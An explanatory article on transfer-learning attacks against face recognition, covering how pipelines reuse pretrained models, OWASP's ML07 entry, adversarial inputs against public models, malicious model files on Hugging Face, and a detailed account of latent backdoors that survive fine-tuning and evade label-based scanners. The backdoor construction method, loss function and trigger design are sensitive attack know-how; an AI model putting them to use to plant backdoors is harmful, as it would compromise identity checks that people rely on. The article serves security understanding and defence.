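# Transfer-learning attacks: malicious pretraining that survives fine-tuning, and its threat to face recognition

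## How face recognition systems are built from pretrained models

Face recognition is the automated comparison of faces to identify a person or confirm their identity. Phones use it for unlocking, and *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) reports that Australian border control had already used it to check passports for more than a decade. The software consists mostly of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training on many examples. Developers commonly start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained. In a transfer-learning attack, someone hides a malicious behaviour in the pretrained model that remains after the developer retrains the model on clean data. The severity of the threat depends on how developers build a face recognition system and which parts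 of the pretrained model they leave unchanged.

### From camera image to decision

A modern face recognition system passes each image through several programs in a row. *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. A detector network returns a box around each face and the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step, which uses geometry and no learning, then turns and crops the face into a standard position based on the landmarks. Next, an antispoofing network judges whether the image shows a live person or a printed photograph or replayed video, and the system rejects faces that fail. For faces that pass, a network called the face feature extractor turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in this system). Finally, a matcher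 compares the embedding with those in a database and reports a match if it is close enough to one of them.

Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart, so the useful information lies in how one embedding compares with another. None of the 512 numbers measures a simple feature such as the width of a nose. To enrol a person, the system stores their embedding in the database. When that person returns, the system computes an embedding from the new image and the matcher compares it with the stored one.

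A common measure for the comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an office door has a decision threshold of 0.35, the lowest similarity the system accepts as a match. The door opens for an employee who enrolled last month, because her new embedding has a similarity of 0.62 to the stored one, an angle of about 52 degrees. It stays shut for a stranger who claims to be her and scores 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees.

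The similarities in this example are invented, but the threshold is close to a real one. *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, Wang and Feng's tutorial for the free computer-vision library OpenCV, uses 0.363. It also gives an equivalent maximum distance of 1.128, since the squared distance between embeddings scaled to length one equals 2 minus twice their similarity. The threshold depends on the photographs used to set it. The 0.363 comes from LFW, a standard test set, while the corresponding value for CFP-FP, a set that pairs frontal views with profiles, is 0.212. A pair of images with a similarity of 0.30 would therefore be classified as two people under the LFW threshold but as one person under the CFP-FP threshold.

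The system will make some errors at any threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own enrolled image that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set rules for logging in to government services. They require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and an antispoofing check for faces, and they recommend a false non-match rate under 5%.

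The employee at the door was an example of verification, or 1:1 comparison, in which the system checks one claimed identity. In identification, or 1:N comparison, the system searches the whole database without a claimed identity, so a stranger has many more chances to match someone. If the false match rate is one in 10,000 and the comparisons are treated as independent, a stranger searched against 10,000 enrolled people has about a 63% chance of at least one false match. At a rate of one in a million, the chance falls to about 1%. An investigator who has time to review a ranked list of candidates can tolerate wrong suggestions. For aircraft boarding and access control, where a person seldom intervenes, NIST considers accuracy at a set match-score threshold the appropriate measure.

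### Classifiers and extractors

There are two ways to build the recognition network, and research on attacks uses both. One is a closed-set classifier, which has one output for each person it is trained to recognize. Given a face, it produces a score for each of these people. It has no output for anyone else, so a company that hires someone must add an output and retrain the network.

In use, an open-set extractor produces embeddings and has no list of names. Because the system compares embeddings, it can recognise people who were not in its training data, a point that *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) makes about privacy. So adding an employee takes one enrolment and no training.

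The two designs are closely related, because developers usually train an extractor as a classifier. During training, the network has an extra part, the head, with outputs for thousands of identities. Many developers use a large-margin loss, a measure of error that deliberately makes the task harder. One common version adds a fixed angle *m* to the angle θ between a face's embedding and the direction that represents the correct person, so that cos θ becomes cos(θ + *m*). To reduce this loss, the network has to group each person's embeddings more tightly. After training, the developer discards the head and keeps the extractor.

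Current systems use extractors. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of how much a stolen embedding reveals about a face, names Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision as commercial services that store embeddings as lasting representations of identity. Le Roux and colleagues also conclude that current systems use extractors, and they criticize most earlier research on backdoors in face recognition for testing identity classifiers instead. Evidence about transfer-learning attacks on a classifier, which chooses from a list of names, does not necessarily apply to a system that compares embeddings.

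A supplier's accuracy figures also need care, because an open-set test is fair only if the people in it were absent from the training data. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), overlap between the test and training data inflates measured accuracy at low false match rates by an order of magnitude.

### Which weights stay the supplier's

Transfer learning reuses what a network learned on one task as the basis for another. The network a developer builds this way is called the downstream model. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on data for the new task. The amount of fine-tuning matters to a malicious supplier because any weight the developer doesn't change keeps the value the supplier gave it.

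In the simplest form, the developer does no training. They download an extractor, enrol people and set a threshold, leaving every weight in the network as the supplier provided it. In Wang and Feng's tutorial, for example, the user downloads two pretrained files, one for detection and one for recognition, and the sample code compares two faces. This is often enough with an open-set extractor, which already handles new people.

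Tuning only the last layers takes more work. A network processes an image in layers, each taking the output of the one before. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure for a pretrained model of *N* layers. The developer copies the first *N* − 1 layers, attaches a new final layer for the new task, freezes the first *K* layers so that fine-tuning does not change their weights, and trains the rest. With 16 layers and *K* = 14, the first 14 layers stay exactly as the supplier left them, the fifteenth starts from the supplier's weights and is then trained, and the sixteenth is new. Yao and colleagues add that the supplier's instructions often specify *K*, and that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer, which leaves every layer before it unchanged.

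Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The supplier still influences the result, because training starts from the supplier's weights and a short run on a small dataset may not move them far. Experiments are needed to determine how far the weights must move before a hidden behaviour stops working.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) became popular as a way to adapt large language models with less computation, and it also works on other networks with large weight matrices. The developer freezes the supplier's weights and trains a small correction to add to them. If *W* is the supplier's matrix for one layer, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the developer trains only 8,192 weights, about 3% as many. *W* stays the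 same, but the correction changes the layer's output. Some developers later merge the correction into *W* to save computing time. The stored weights then differ from the supplier's, but they are still the sum of the supplier's weights and the correction.

### How widely developers reuse face models

Nobody seems to have counted how many working face recognition systems run on someone else's model. Le Roux and colleagues call it common practice for providers to outsource data collection and training, but give no figures. Commercial services are hard to inspect. *Mask-up* (2024), an audit of thirteen face recognition platforms, found that its four commercial ones disclosed neither the model nor the training data. The exchange of open models is visible and extensive.

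DeepFace, a free Python library, provides ten ready-made recognition models through one interface, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The *Mask-up* audit took its nine open models from this library, along with the default thresholds for deciding whether two faces match. A 2024 snapshot of Ecosyste.ms' *face_recognition_models* page lists 183,238 downloads in one month for an older package of face models, and 392 code repositories that depended on it. The package's latest release was by then more than six years old. Download counts include automated installations and repeat downloads, so they show that reuse is routine but not how many doors or phones depend on these models.

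Models also pass through several hands. InsightFace, a project and commercial supplier, releases a package called buffalo_l that contains a face detector and a recogniser. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosts a copy adapted for Immich, a photo library that users run on their own machines. Another copy, described on Hugging Face's *face detect gguf* page, uses a different file format for a program called LocalAI. Each conversion adds a party who could have altered the weights, and the end user has to trust all of them, though there is no sign of anything wrong with these copies. Hugging Face holds more than two million models of all kinds, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this sharing of models to the trade in software packages, where one faulty component can end up in many products.

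Weaknesses in face recognition have already spread from suppliers to apps this way, without any backdoor. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) examined liveness checks that outside suppliers sell to app makers, then tested synthetic video against real apps that relied on them. The attack succeeded against every app tested.

Developers reuse pretrained face recognition models mainly because they lack the data to train their own. VGG-Face, an early open model from 2015, was trained on 2.6 million images. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Glint360K, the training set behind InsightFace's antelopev2, has 17 million images of 360,000 people. The recogniser in buffalo_l was trained on a set of 600,000 identities. An employer with a few hundred staff photographs has far too few to train a comparable model, and Zelenkova and colleagues point out that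 ordinary businesses often lack the computing power as well. Pretrained models, by contrast, are free to download. *Protego* (2025), which aims to protect personal photographs from unwanted face searches, expects a snooper to use one because good ones are plentiful and Azure now approves users of its face service by hand.

InsightFace allows commercial use of its code, but its *Enterprise Face & Person AI* page restricts the free pretrained models to non-commercial academic research. A company can buy a licence for those models, or for closed models that InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing* page advertises as more accurate. It can also use the pair of models in OpenCV's collection, which are licensed for commercial use. A company that pays for a licence gets the right to use the weights, but still doesn't know what the supplier put into them.

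### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or written into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a feature, such as a sticker or a particular pair of glasses. Yao and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that identifies anyone with a certain facial tattoo as Elon Musk. An attacker can create this backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels to the target's name, so that the network learns the false rule along with its proper task. An extractor outputs an embedding instead of a name, so the trigger has to change the embedding.

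Without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary accuracy tests are poor protection. The false match rate has the same limitation. NIST defines its one-in-10,000 requirement for a "zero-effort impostor attempt", in which someone simply presents their own face. A backdoored extractor could meet that requirement and still accept a person who wears the trigger. NIST does not mention backdoors in its guidelines, but it does note that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". This is one of its reasons for allowing a face to count towards a login only together with a physical device that the user holds.

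## What counts as a transfer-learning attack

OWASP (2023), a non-profit that publishes free software security guidance, lists the transfer-learning attack as ML07:2023 in its *Machine Learning Security Top 10*. The entry defines it as an attack in which someone "trains a model on one task and then fine-tunes it on another task" to make the model behave undesirably.

In OWASP's example, an attacker trains a model on manipulated images of faces to get past a security firm's face recognition system. The firm's system then uses the attacker's model and starts to misidentify people. The attacker can now present a manipulated image of themselves and pass as a legitimate user.

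OWASP scores the attack 5 ("easy") for exploitability and 1 ("difficult") for detectability. The detectability score is low because a compromised model's results may look correct. A malicious software package, by comparison, scores 5 ("easy") for detectability. The ratings are not entirely consistent, since OWASP also gives the attack a technical score of 5 ("difficult") because it takes a high level of expertise. OWASP describes the table as a sample for this one scenario, so the scores are of little use for judging the risk to any particular system.

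The entry comes from draft v0.3 of the list, which OWASP still describes on its project page as a draft that changes often. The 2026 Top 10 that the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September is a separate list for applications built on large language models. Other organisations still use the 2023 entry. For example, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists ML07:2023 among the references on the *OWASP ML Security Top 10* page of its AI governance framework.

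### A tighter definition

OWASP's definition and its example differ on who does what. In the definition, the attacker both trains and fine-tunes the model, whereas in the example the attacker trains a model that the security firm's system then uses. OWASP doesn't mention whether the firm fine-tunes it. Read literally, the definition covers someone who downloads a benign face model and fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose on their own computer, but not a malicious supplier who never fine-tunes anything. OWASP's advice on prevention fits the example better, since it concerns malicious knowledge that passes from the attacker's model to the target's.

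The example also leaves open why the manipulated image works. The attacker may have trained the model to respond to a trigger in the image, or the image may be an adversarial input, altered to exploit weaknesses that honestly trained networks also have. The two cases would require different defences.

In a transfer-learning attack, an attacker puts a chosen behaviour into a pretrained model, a developer fine-tunes that model on data the attacker has not touched, and the behaviour works in the fine-tuned model because of what the attacker did.

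In a transfer-learning attack, the harmful change comes before the fine-tuning, and the developer who does the fine-tuning is honest. The attacker can be the supplier or someone else. For example, someone could alter an honest supplier's weights before the developer downloads them, or plant images in the supplier's training data.

The attacker knows the pretrained model completely but does not see the developer's images or the final weights, or choose which layers the developer freezes. They may be able to guess the task and may have photographs of the person they want to impersonate. Some attacks require even less knowledge. For example, *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that requires little prior knowledge of the developer's tuning data.

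The words "because of what the attacker did" require a comparison with a clean model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a malicious model, and a certain pair of glasses then makes it identify strangers as the company's director in 80 of 100 attempts. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants, is 80%. But large glasses might confuse any face recognition model. If the company fine-tunes a clean model in the same way and the glasses work in 5 of 100 attempts, the attacker's training accounts for the difference of 75 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

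The attacker's change to the weights must survive the developer's own training, but the trigger does not have to work in the model the developer downloads. The latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues, for example, become active only after that training.

An attack on a developer who uses a face feature extractor exactly as supplied is a limiting case. The attacker's job is easier because the backdoor does not have to survive fine-tuning. Experiments on unchanged extractors can show how a backdoor affects face matching, but not whether it would persist through retraining.

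### Other ways to corrupt a model

Data poisoning, OWASP's entry ML02, means tampering with training data. If an attacker slips mislabelled faces into the images a company uses for fine-tuning, the company trains a backdoor into its own model, even if it started from a clean pretrained model. If the attacker poisons the supplier's data instead, the supplier unknowingly produces a malicious pretrained model, and the result is a transfer-learning attack. An attacker can also add photographs to the enrolment database without changing the network, so that the system stores the wrong face under someone's name.

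OWASP's ML10 category, model poisoning, covers attacks that manipulate a model's parameters. In OWASP's example, an attacker changes a bank's cheque reader so that it reads a 5 as a 2. An attacker with access to a finished face recognition model could insert a backdoor in the same way. The backdoor might be identical to one from a malicious supplier, but it doesn't have to survive fine-tuning because the attacker inserts it after the last round of training.

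Malicious code in a model file works differently. Some file formats can contain code that the computer runs when it opens the file, before fine-tuning begins. This code might steal data or give an attacker control of the computer, even if the weights in the file are those of a good face recognition model. OWASP's entry on supply chain attacks, ML06, covers altered models as well as altered software, so a transfer-learning attack can fall under both ML06 and ML07.

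Developers can also inherit faults that, unlike backdoors, nobody intended. If a supplier trained a model on few images of elderly people, it may confuse elderly faces, and the fault may persist after fine-tuning because, as with a backdoor, the weights responsible have not changed enough. Intent is hard to establish from weights alone, but a response to one specific, unusual pattern is much harder to explain as an accident than a high error rate for a whole group.

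### Attacks on honest public models

An attack that exploits a benign but public pretrained model is the hardest case to separate from a transfer-learning attack. The attacker can download the same model as the developer, study the layers it shares with the downstream model, and compute an image that fools that downstream model. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (Rezaei and Liu's 2019 survey) identifies this public availability as the main weakness of transfer learning.

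The first extensive experiments came from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. Their attacker has one photograph to alter and another of the person to impersonate. The attacker makes small changes to the first until the reused layers respond to it much as they respond to the second. If *T* is the function that turns an image into the output of the last frozen layer, *s* is the starting photograph and *t* is the target's photograph, the attacker looks for an altered image *x* that makes

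distance(*T*(*x*), *T*(*t*))

as small as possible, while the visible difference between *x* and *s* stays below a limit. If the two images produce exactly the same output at the last frozen layer, every later layer receives the same input for both. The model must then give both images the same name, however the developer trained those later layers. In practice the match is imperfect, because the attacker can change the photograph only slightly.

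For faces, Wang and colleagues used VGG-Face, a 16-layer model trained to recognise 2,622 people, and built a downstream classifier for 65 other public figures. They froze the first 15 layers and trained a new final layer. The classifier identified 98.55% of ordinary test photographs correctly. They drew 1,000 random pairs of photographs and altered the first in each pair to make the classifier mistake that person for the second. They succeeded in 92.6% of cases, often making the classifier mistake a man for a woman or the reverse. When any wrong name counted as success, the rate was 100%. The researchers inspected the images and could not see the changes.

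The attack's success depended heavily on how much of the pretrained model the developer had kept. A traffic-sign classifier with 10 of 16 layers frozen gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 43.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a flower classifier with full fine-tuning. The tasks and models also differed, so freezing may not explain the whole gap. Full fine-tuning did not always help. Wang and colleagues built a classifier of ants and bees by following a tutorial for PyTorch, a neural-network library, and the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with frozen layers and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. They think the weights barely changed because the training run was short and used small steps. The classifier also had only two possible answers, so any mistake was the one the attacker wanted.

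Developers of face classifiers had a good reason to freeze layers anyway. The accuracy of the 65-person classifier fell to 75.85% with full fine-tuning because its training set was small.

An attacker first has to know which pretrained model the developer used. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it when only the last layer is new. For each candidate model, they computed images that drive the output of the reused layers to zero. If the candidate is correct, the new layer receives inputs close to zero and gives every class a nearly equal score. Otherwise, the scores are uneven as usual. The method identified the correct source for all seven downstream models they tested. A fairly effective defence was to retrain the downstream model so that its internal outputs move away from those of the public model. For faces, this cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen identity from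 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy fell to 95.69%. It did much less against attacks that sought any misidentification, which still succeeded 91.45% of the time.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, removed the need for a photograph of the target. Their attacker knows only the pretrained model and wants the classifier to accept an image as any one of the people it recognises. The attack exploits softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. With two people, and an image that activates only one feature, with strength *x*, the probability of the first person is

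*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁ − *w*₂)*x*))

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights that connect the feature to each person. Take weights of 0.02 and 0.01, chosen here for illustration. At a strength of 24, about the average for the strongest feature in a normal face image, *p* is 56%. At 1,000, the strength Rezaei and Liu aimed for, it exceeds 99.99%. The classifier becomes almost certain although the image contains no sign of the person beyond a single exaggerated feature.

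The attack was tested on classifiers that reused VGG-Face with a new final layer. With five enrolled people, about 88% of the computed images produced a match with over 99% confidence. With twenty people, the figure was 79%, and it took 413 images to match every person at least once. The classifiers were already weak, since 12.6% of ordinary photographs of strangers also produced a confident match in the five-person test. Adding an output for "none of these people" led the classifier to reject all the strangers' photographs, but it still accepted 78% of the computed images.

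Simple checks worked better. The strongest feature in any normal face the researchers measured had a value of 47, so a limit of about 50 would catch an image with a value of 1,000. When they kept their images within that limit, the attack almost never worked. They warned that the limit could also reject some genuine faces. Another type of classifier, which models the whole pattern of features, rejected every computed image but accepted 7.38% of strangers.

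These results come from classifiers, and some apply to extractors better than others. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so an enormous value in one position gives an attacker no special advantage. An embedding with only one non-zero number would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 to a stored embedding of 512 numbers, far below the OpenCV threshold of 0.363. The method of Wang and colleagues applies more directly. If a system uses a public extractor unchanged, an attacker with a photograph of an enrolled person can compute that person's approximate embedding and search for an altered image whose embedding is close to it. *Headless Horseman* (2020) likewise found that an attacker could use the public feature extractor alone, without knowing the developer's data or classes, and advised against using public pretrained networks for sensitive applications without precautions.

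None of this makes an honest public model malicious, and attacks on such a model need different defences from a backdoor. Keeping the choice of pretrained model secret makes an adversarial input harder to compute, but does not protect against a backdoor the supplier has already installed. Using a trustworthy supplier removes the danger of a deliberate backdoor but not of adversarial inputs. The attacks on honest models do show that a downstream model can keep enough of the pretrained model's internal behaviour for an attacker to exploit it without seeing the new weights. They do not show that a particular backdoor will persist, because that depends on the weights that produce the response to the trigger.

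### Recorded incidents

Security companies have found malicious code in the files of models on public sites. In 2024, the software security company JFrog described a model on Hugging Face that could run code on the computer of anyone who loaded it. The title of its report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, uses "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. JFrog's scan of the site flagged around 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. About a fifth of them opened a connection that could let an attacker control the computer remotely. JFrog noted that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the flagged models.

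A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two more models on Hugging Face with malicious code, which the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Both used Pickle, a format for Python data that can run code when a program opens the file. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a working attack. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software organisation, records in its *nullifAI* entry that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of disclosure. Developers also improved the scanner to detect threats in damaged Pickle files, which can still run code.

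These reports show that people upload harmful models to the sites developers use, but they contain no confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a face recognition model. This is weak evidence of safety. A scanner that looks for dangerous instructions in a file will not detect weights that respond to a particular pair of glasses. The victim may not notice either, because a false match caused by a trigger looks like any other successful match in the access log. To confirm a case, an investigator would need the original weights, a trigger that works repeatedly and a clean model for comparison. Few organisations are likely to keep or collect all of these after a single wrong match.

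Such backdoors may also be rare, because someone who can persuade a company to load a malicious file may gain control of its computer at once, without training a model or waiting for the company to deploy it. A backdoor in the weights is more useful to an attacker who expects the company to scan its files for code, or who wants to get past a particular camera without leaving signs of a break-in.

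## Why a backdoor survives when early layers are frozen

A backdoor in the weights of a pretrained face model is useless to an attacker if the developer's training removes it. In 2019, Yao and colleagues designed the latent backdoor to survive that training, but it works only if the developer freezes the network's early layers.

### Why an ordinary backdoor disappears

The last layer of a classifier holds a set of weights for each person it can recognise, and it combines these with the features from the layer before to give each person a score. An ordinary backdoor raises the target's score whenever the trigger appears. A developer who reuses the model for a new task replaces the last layer, which removes the link between the trigger and the target's name. The new layer is trained on clean photographs that do not contain the trigger, so nothing in training teaches it to connect the trigger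 with anyone in particular. The earlier layers may still respond to the trigger, and the new classifier may even misidentify someone who wears it, but the attacker no longer controls which name the classifier gives.

Another, simpler obstacle is that a public model of celebrities has no output for the office employee an attacker wants to impersonate, so it can't contain an ordinary backdoor for that person. In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Yao writes that experiments confirmed that ordinary triggers are lost in transfer learning, but he gives no figures. A conventional attacker would therefore have only the short period between the developer's fine-tuning and the system's launch to insert a backdoor.

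### Tying the trigger to a face instead of a name

The slides for the conference talk, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the attack with a joke. A doctoral student learns that her department will install a face recognition system and that the people it recognises will include her adviser. She hides a backdoor targeting him in the public model the department is likely to use. Five years later, the system identifies her as her adviser, and she approves her own thesis.

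The attacker needs a clean pretrained model and some photographs of the target. They retrain the model on a task that includes the target, choose an internal layer, number *k*, that the developer will probably freeze, and record the typical output of the target's photographs at that layer. Next, they compute a trigger that pushes any face's output at that layer towards the target's, and adjust the model's weights to bring the two outputs closer still. Finally, they restore the original last layer. The released model again recognises only its original celebrities and has no output label for the target, so a tool such as Neural Cleanse, which searches a model's output labels for triggers, has no relevant label to search. The model's instructions advise developers to freeze at least the first *k* layers.

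The developer then unknowingly completes the backdoor by training the system to recognise the target. The new layers learn which outputs of layer *k* indicate that person, and the trigger already produces those outputs. Yao points out that the label doesn't matter, so a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the developer calls him "Musk" or "Tesla Founder". If the developer never adds Musk, the backdoor stays dormant.

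While adjusting the weights, the attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible:

*J* = ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + *λ* · *D*(*F*ₖ(*x* with trigger), *φ*)

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label, *F*(*x*) is the model's prediction, *F*ₖ is the output of layer *k*, and *φ* is the target's typical output at that layer.

The term ℓ measures the usual classification error on clean images, and including it preserves the model's normal accuracy while the attacker changes the weights. *D* is the mean squared difference between layer *k*'s output for a triggered image and its typical output for the target. Reducing *D* brings the output for every triggered face, whoever it belongs to, closer to that typical output. The number *λ* sets the balance between accuracy and a close match. Because *D* involves no label, the match at layer *k* does not depend on the layer that the developer discards.

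The attacker has to compute the trigger pattern, because an arbitrary sticker usually fails. Yao and colleagues tried 100 random patterns on a traffic-sign model, and each succeeded less than 20% of the time. Plain white, yellow and blue squares succeeded less than 5.5% of the time. A computed pattern already moves images part of the way towards the target, so the weights need less adjustment.

### How close the match has to be

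Yao and colleagues state a lemma that the latent backdoor will "with a high probability" become a working one if the developer freezes at least the first *k* layers and includes the target as a label. Their reasoning, the same as in the 2018 attacks on honest models, is that images that match at a frozen layer get the same answer however the developer trains the later layers.

If the frozen layers produced identical outputs for triggered and genuine inputs, the later layers would certainly give both the same answer. But the outputs are only similar, and the later layers could magnify a small difference into a different answer. The argument therefore holds only if that magnification is limited.

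Let *u* be the output of layer *k* for a triggered image and *v* its output for a genuine photograph of the target, and suppose that the distance between them is at most *e*. Suppose also that no score from the new layers can change by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. The target's score is then at most *Le* lower for the triggered image than for the genuine one, and any other person's score is at most *Le* higher. So the target's lead over the nearest rival shrinks by at most twice that amount:

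lead(*u*) ≥ lead(*v*) − 2*Le*

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* = 3, *e* = 0.2 and the target's lead on the genuine photograph is 2. The lead falls by at most 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, which leaves at least 0.8, so the classifier still outputs the target. If the developer's training had produced an *L* of 6, the lead could fall by as much as 2.4, and that output would no longer be guaranteed. The attack might still work, because the bound describes the worst case.

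The attacker controls *e*, while the developer unwittingly determines *L* and the lead. If only the last layer is new, *L* is the length of the longest weight vector in that layer. The lead tends to be large in a well-trained classifier, because training favours confident recognition of the right person. Training the classifier well may therefore make the backdoor more reliable. A classifier that fails to recognise the target's genuine photographs has no lead to preserve, which is one reason the lemma establishes only a high probability.

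A small *e* is also hard to achieve. Layer 14 of VGG-Face, the model in the face experiments, outputs 4,096 numbers. Two such outputs are 0.2 apart when their mean squared difference is about 0.00001. Training reduces *D* on average, but the bound requires a small distance for the particular image the attacker shows to the camera. Yao and colleagues do not give values for *e* or *L*, so the evidence that the match is close enough comes from their experiments.

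### The face experiments

In their main face test, Yao and colleagues adapted VGG-Face to recognise 65 public figures it did not already recognise. They picked one at random as the target and gave the attacker 45 photographs of that person, which they removed from the developer's training set. The attacker also used about 3,000 images of 31 other people. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image. The developer froze the first 14 of 16 layers and trained the last two on about 6,000 photographs. Yao and colleagues then added the trigger to images of other people, and the classifier identified every one as the target.

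Across 20 repetitions of the test with a single photograph of the target, the average success rate was 92.4%. Images of eight other people were enough for the attacker to reach 100% success, and with images of only two the rate was still 83.6%.

In these tests the attacker's and the developer's photographs came from the same collection, which favours the attacker. Yao and colleagues removed that advantage in a second experiment. Their hypothetical attacker wanted to be able to pass as a future US president, so prepared backdoors for several leading politicians before the election, using ten low-resolution headshots of each from Google. The developer trained on frames from high-resolution YouTube videos of members of Congress.

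| Downstream classifier | Photographs of the target | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 public figures | 45 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 65 public figures | 1 (average) | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| 13 politicians | 10 | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| 13 politicians | 1 (average) | 90.0% | 96.7% |

One pretrained model can hold backdoors for several people, each with its own trigger. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% when it targeted up to three politicians and fell to about 60% with nine, because the attacker had to match more triggers to more faces with the same weights. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

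The attack can also work when the new task is not face recognition. Yao and colleagues put a backdoor into VGG-Face and then reused the model to identify people by their irises. With three iris images of the target, the attack succeeded every time in a classifier for 520 people. In a smaller test, the attacker used images of the target's eyes cropped from headshots found online, while the developer used smartphone photographs of eight volunteers. The attack succeeded 90.8% of the time.

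In the main face test, the downstream classifier built from the backdoored model recognised 91.8% of clean photographs, compared with 97.4% for one built from the clean VGG-Face. Yao and colleagues call these figures comparable, but the error rate more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. (Another of their tables gives 97.7% for the clean version.) The digit, traffic-sign and iris classifiers lost no accuracy, so the problem may be specific to this face model. A developer who also built a classifier from a trusted copy of VGG-Face would probably notice the difference, but one who had only the malicious copy would have no baseline and might blame the photographs.

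The results table lists the clean model's accuracy but not how often the same trigger causes that model to misclassify images. The attacker computes the trigger before changing the weights for the backdoor, so the trigger might cause errors in a clean model some of the time. Without that comparison, it isn't possible to attribute the whole 100% to the backdoor. Yao and colleagues also added the triggers to the image files digitally, which Yao calls unrealistic in his thesis.

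### When the developer trains an earlier layer

The bound holds only if the developer leaves the first *k* layers unchanged. Yao and colleagues placed the backdoor at layer 14 and varied the number of frozen layers from 0 to 15. When the developer trained any layer before layer 14, the attack's success rate fell to 0%.

The paper and the slides differ slightly on the limit. According to the paper, the developer has to train a layer before the attacker's, while according to the slides, training the attacker's layer itself is enough. The lemma requires layer *k* to stay frozen, so its guarantee does not apply in either case.

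The bound suggests a fall, but not necessarily to zero. Training an earlier layer changes the outputs of layer 14 for both triggered and genuine images, but *e* could have stayed small. A likely explanation is that training on clean photographs helps preserve the features of ordinary faces but not the response to the trigger. The result comes from one model and one way of inserting the backdoor, so it does not establish that every backdoor is this fragile.

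An attacker therefore wants to place the backdoor as early in the network as possible. Yao and colleagues could not get it to work well much before layer 14. The preceding layer outputs about 25,000 numbers per image, and their method often failed to match so many at once. They thought an attacker with much more data and computing power might succeed.

### Whether developers freeze the layers

The attacker does not need to know exactly how many layers the developer will freeze. With the backdoor at layer 14, the attack's success rate was 100% whether the developer froze the first 14 layers or the first 15. The attack fails only if the developer trains more of the network than the supplier recommends, which they may do for reasons unrelated to security, such as disappointing accuracy.

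Yao calls it common practice to retrain only the last few layers. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020), a study of what models reveal about their training data, reports always freezing part of the pretrained model when that model is complex. According to *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on copying neural networks by causing hardware faults, developers normally train only the last layer if the new task closely resembles the old one, and the whole network if the tasks differ a lot and they have enough data. A company that adapts a celebrity face model to its own staff has a very similar task and little data, both of which favour freezing.

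These are claims about common practice, and a survey of developers would be better evidence. More recently, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, call the frozen-layer assumption restrictive and treat full fine-tuning as more realistic. The older assumption may be more accurate for face recognition, because a developer who uses an open-set extractor as supplied freezes every layer, even if the supplier doesn't advise it. However, Yao and colleagues tested only classifiers.

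A layer's output can also change while its weights are frozen. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using running averages of the data they have processed. In some software these averages keep changing even in frozen layers unless the developer switches the updates off, which would increase *e* without any change to the frozen weights. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) examined a method for identifying which pretrained model a developer used. The method depends on the downstream model keeping the original's internal features, and the evidence became much weaker when the researchers fine-tuned layers of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. They suspected that shifting batch normalisation averages were the cause. VGG-Face has no batch normalisation layers, so the experiments of Yao and colleagues could not reveal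 this effect.

*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, however, argues that a network's feature extractor stays close to the original even after a developer retrains the whole network. This similarity matters for adversarial inputs, which exploit features that ordinary faces also use. In the test at layer 14, any similarity that remained was not enough to preserve the latent backdoor.

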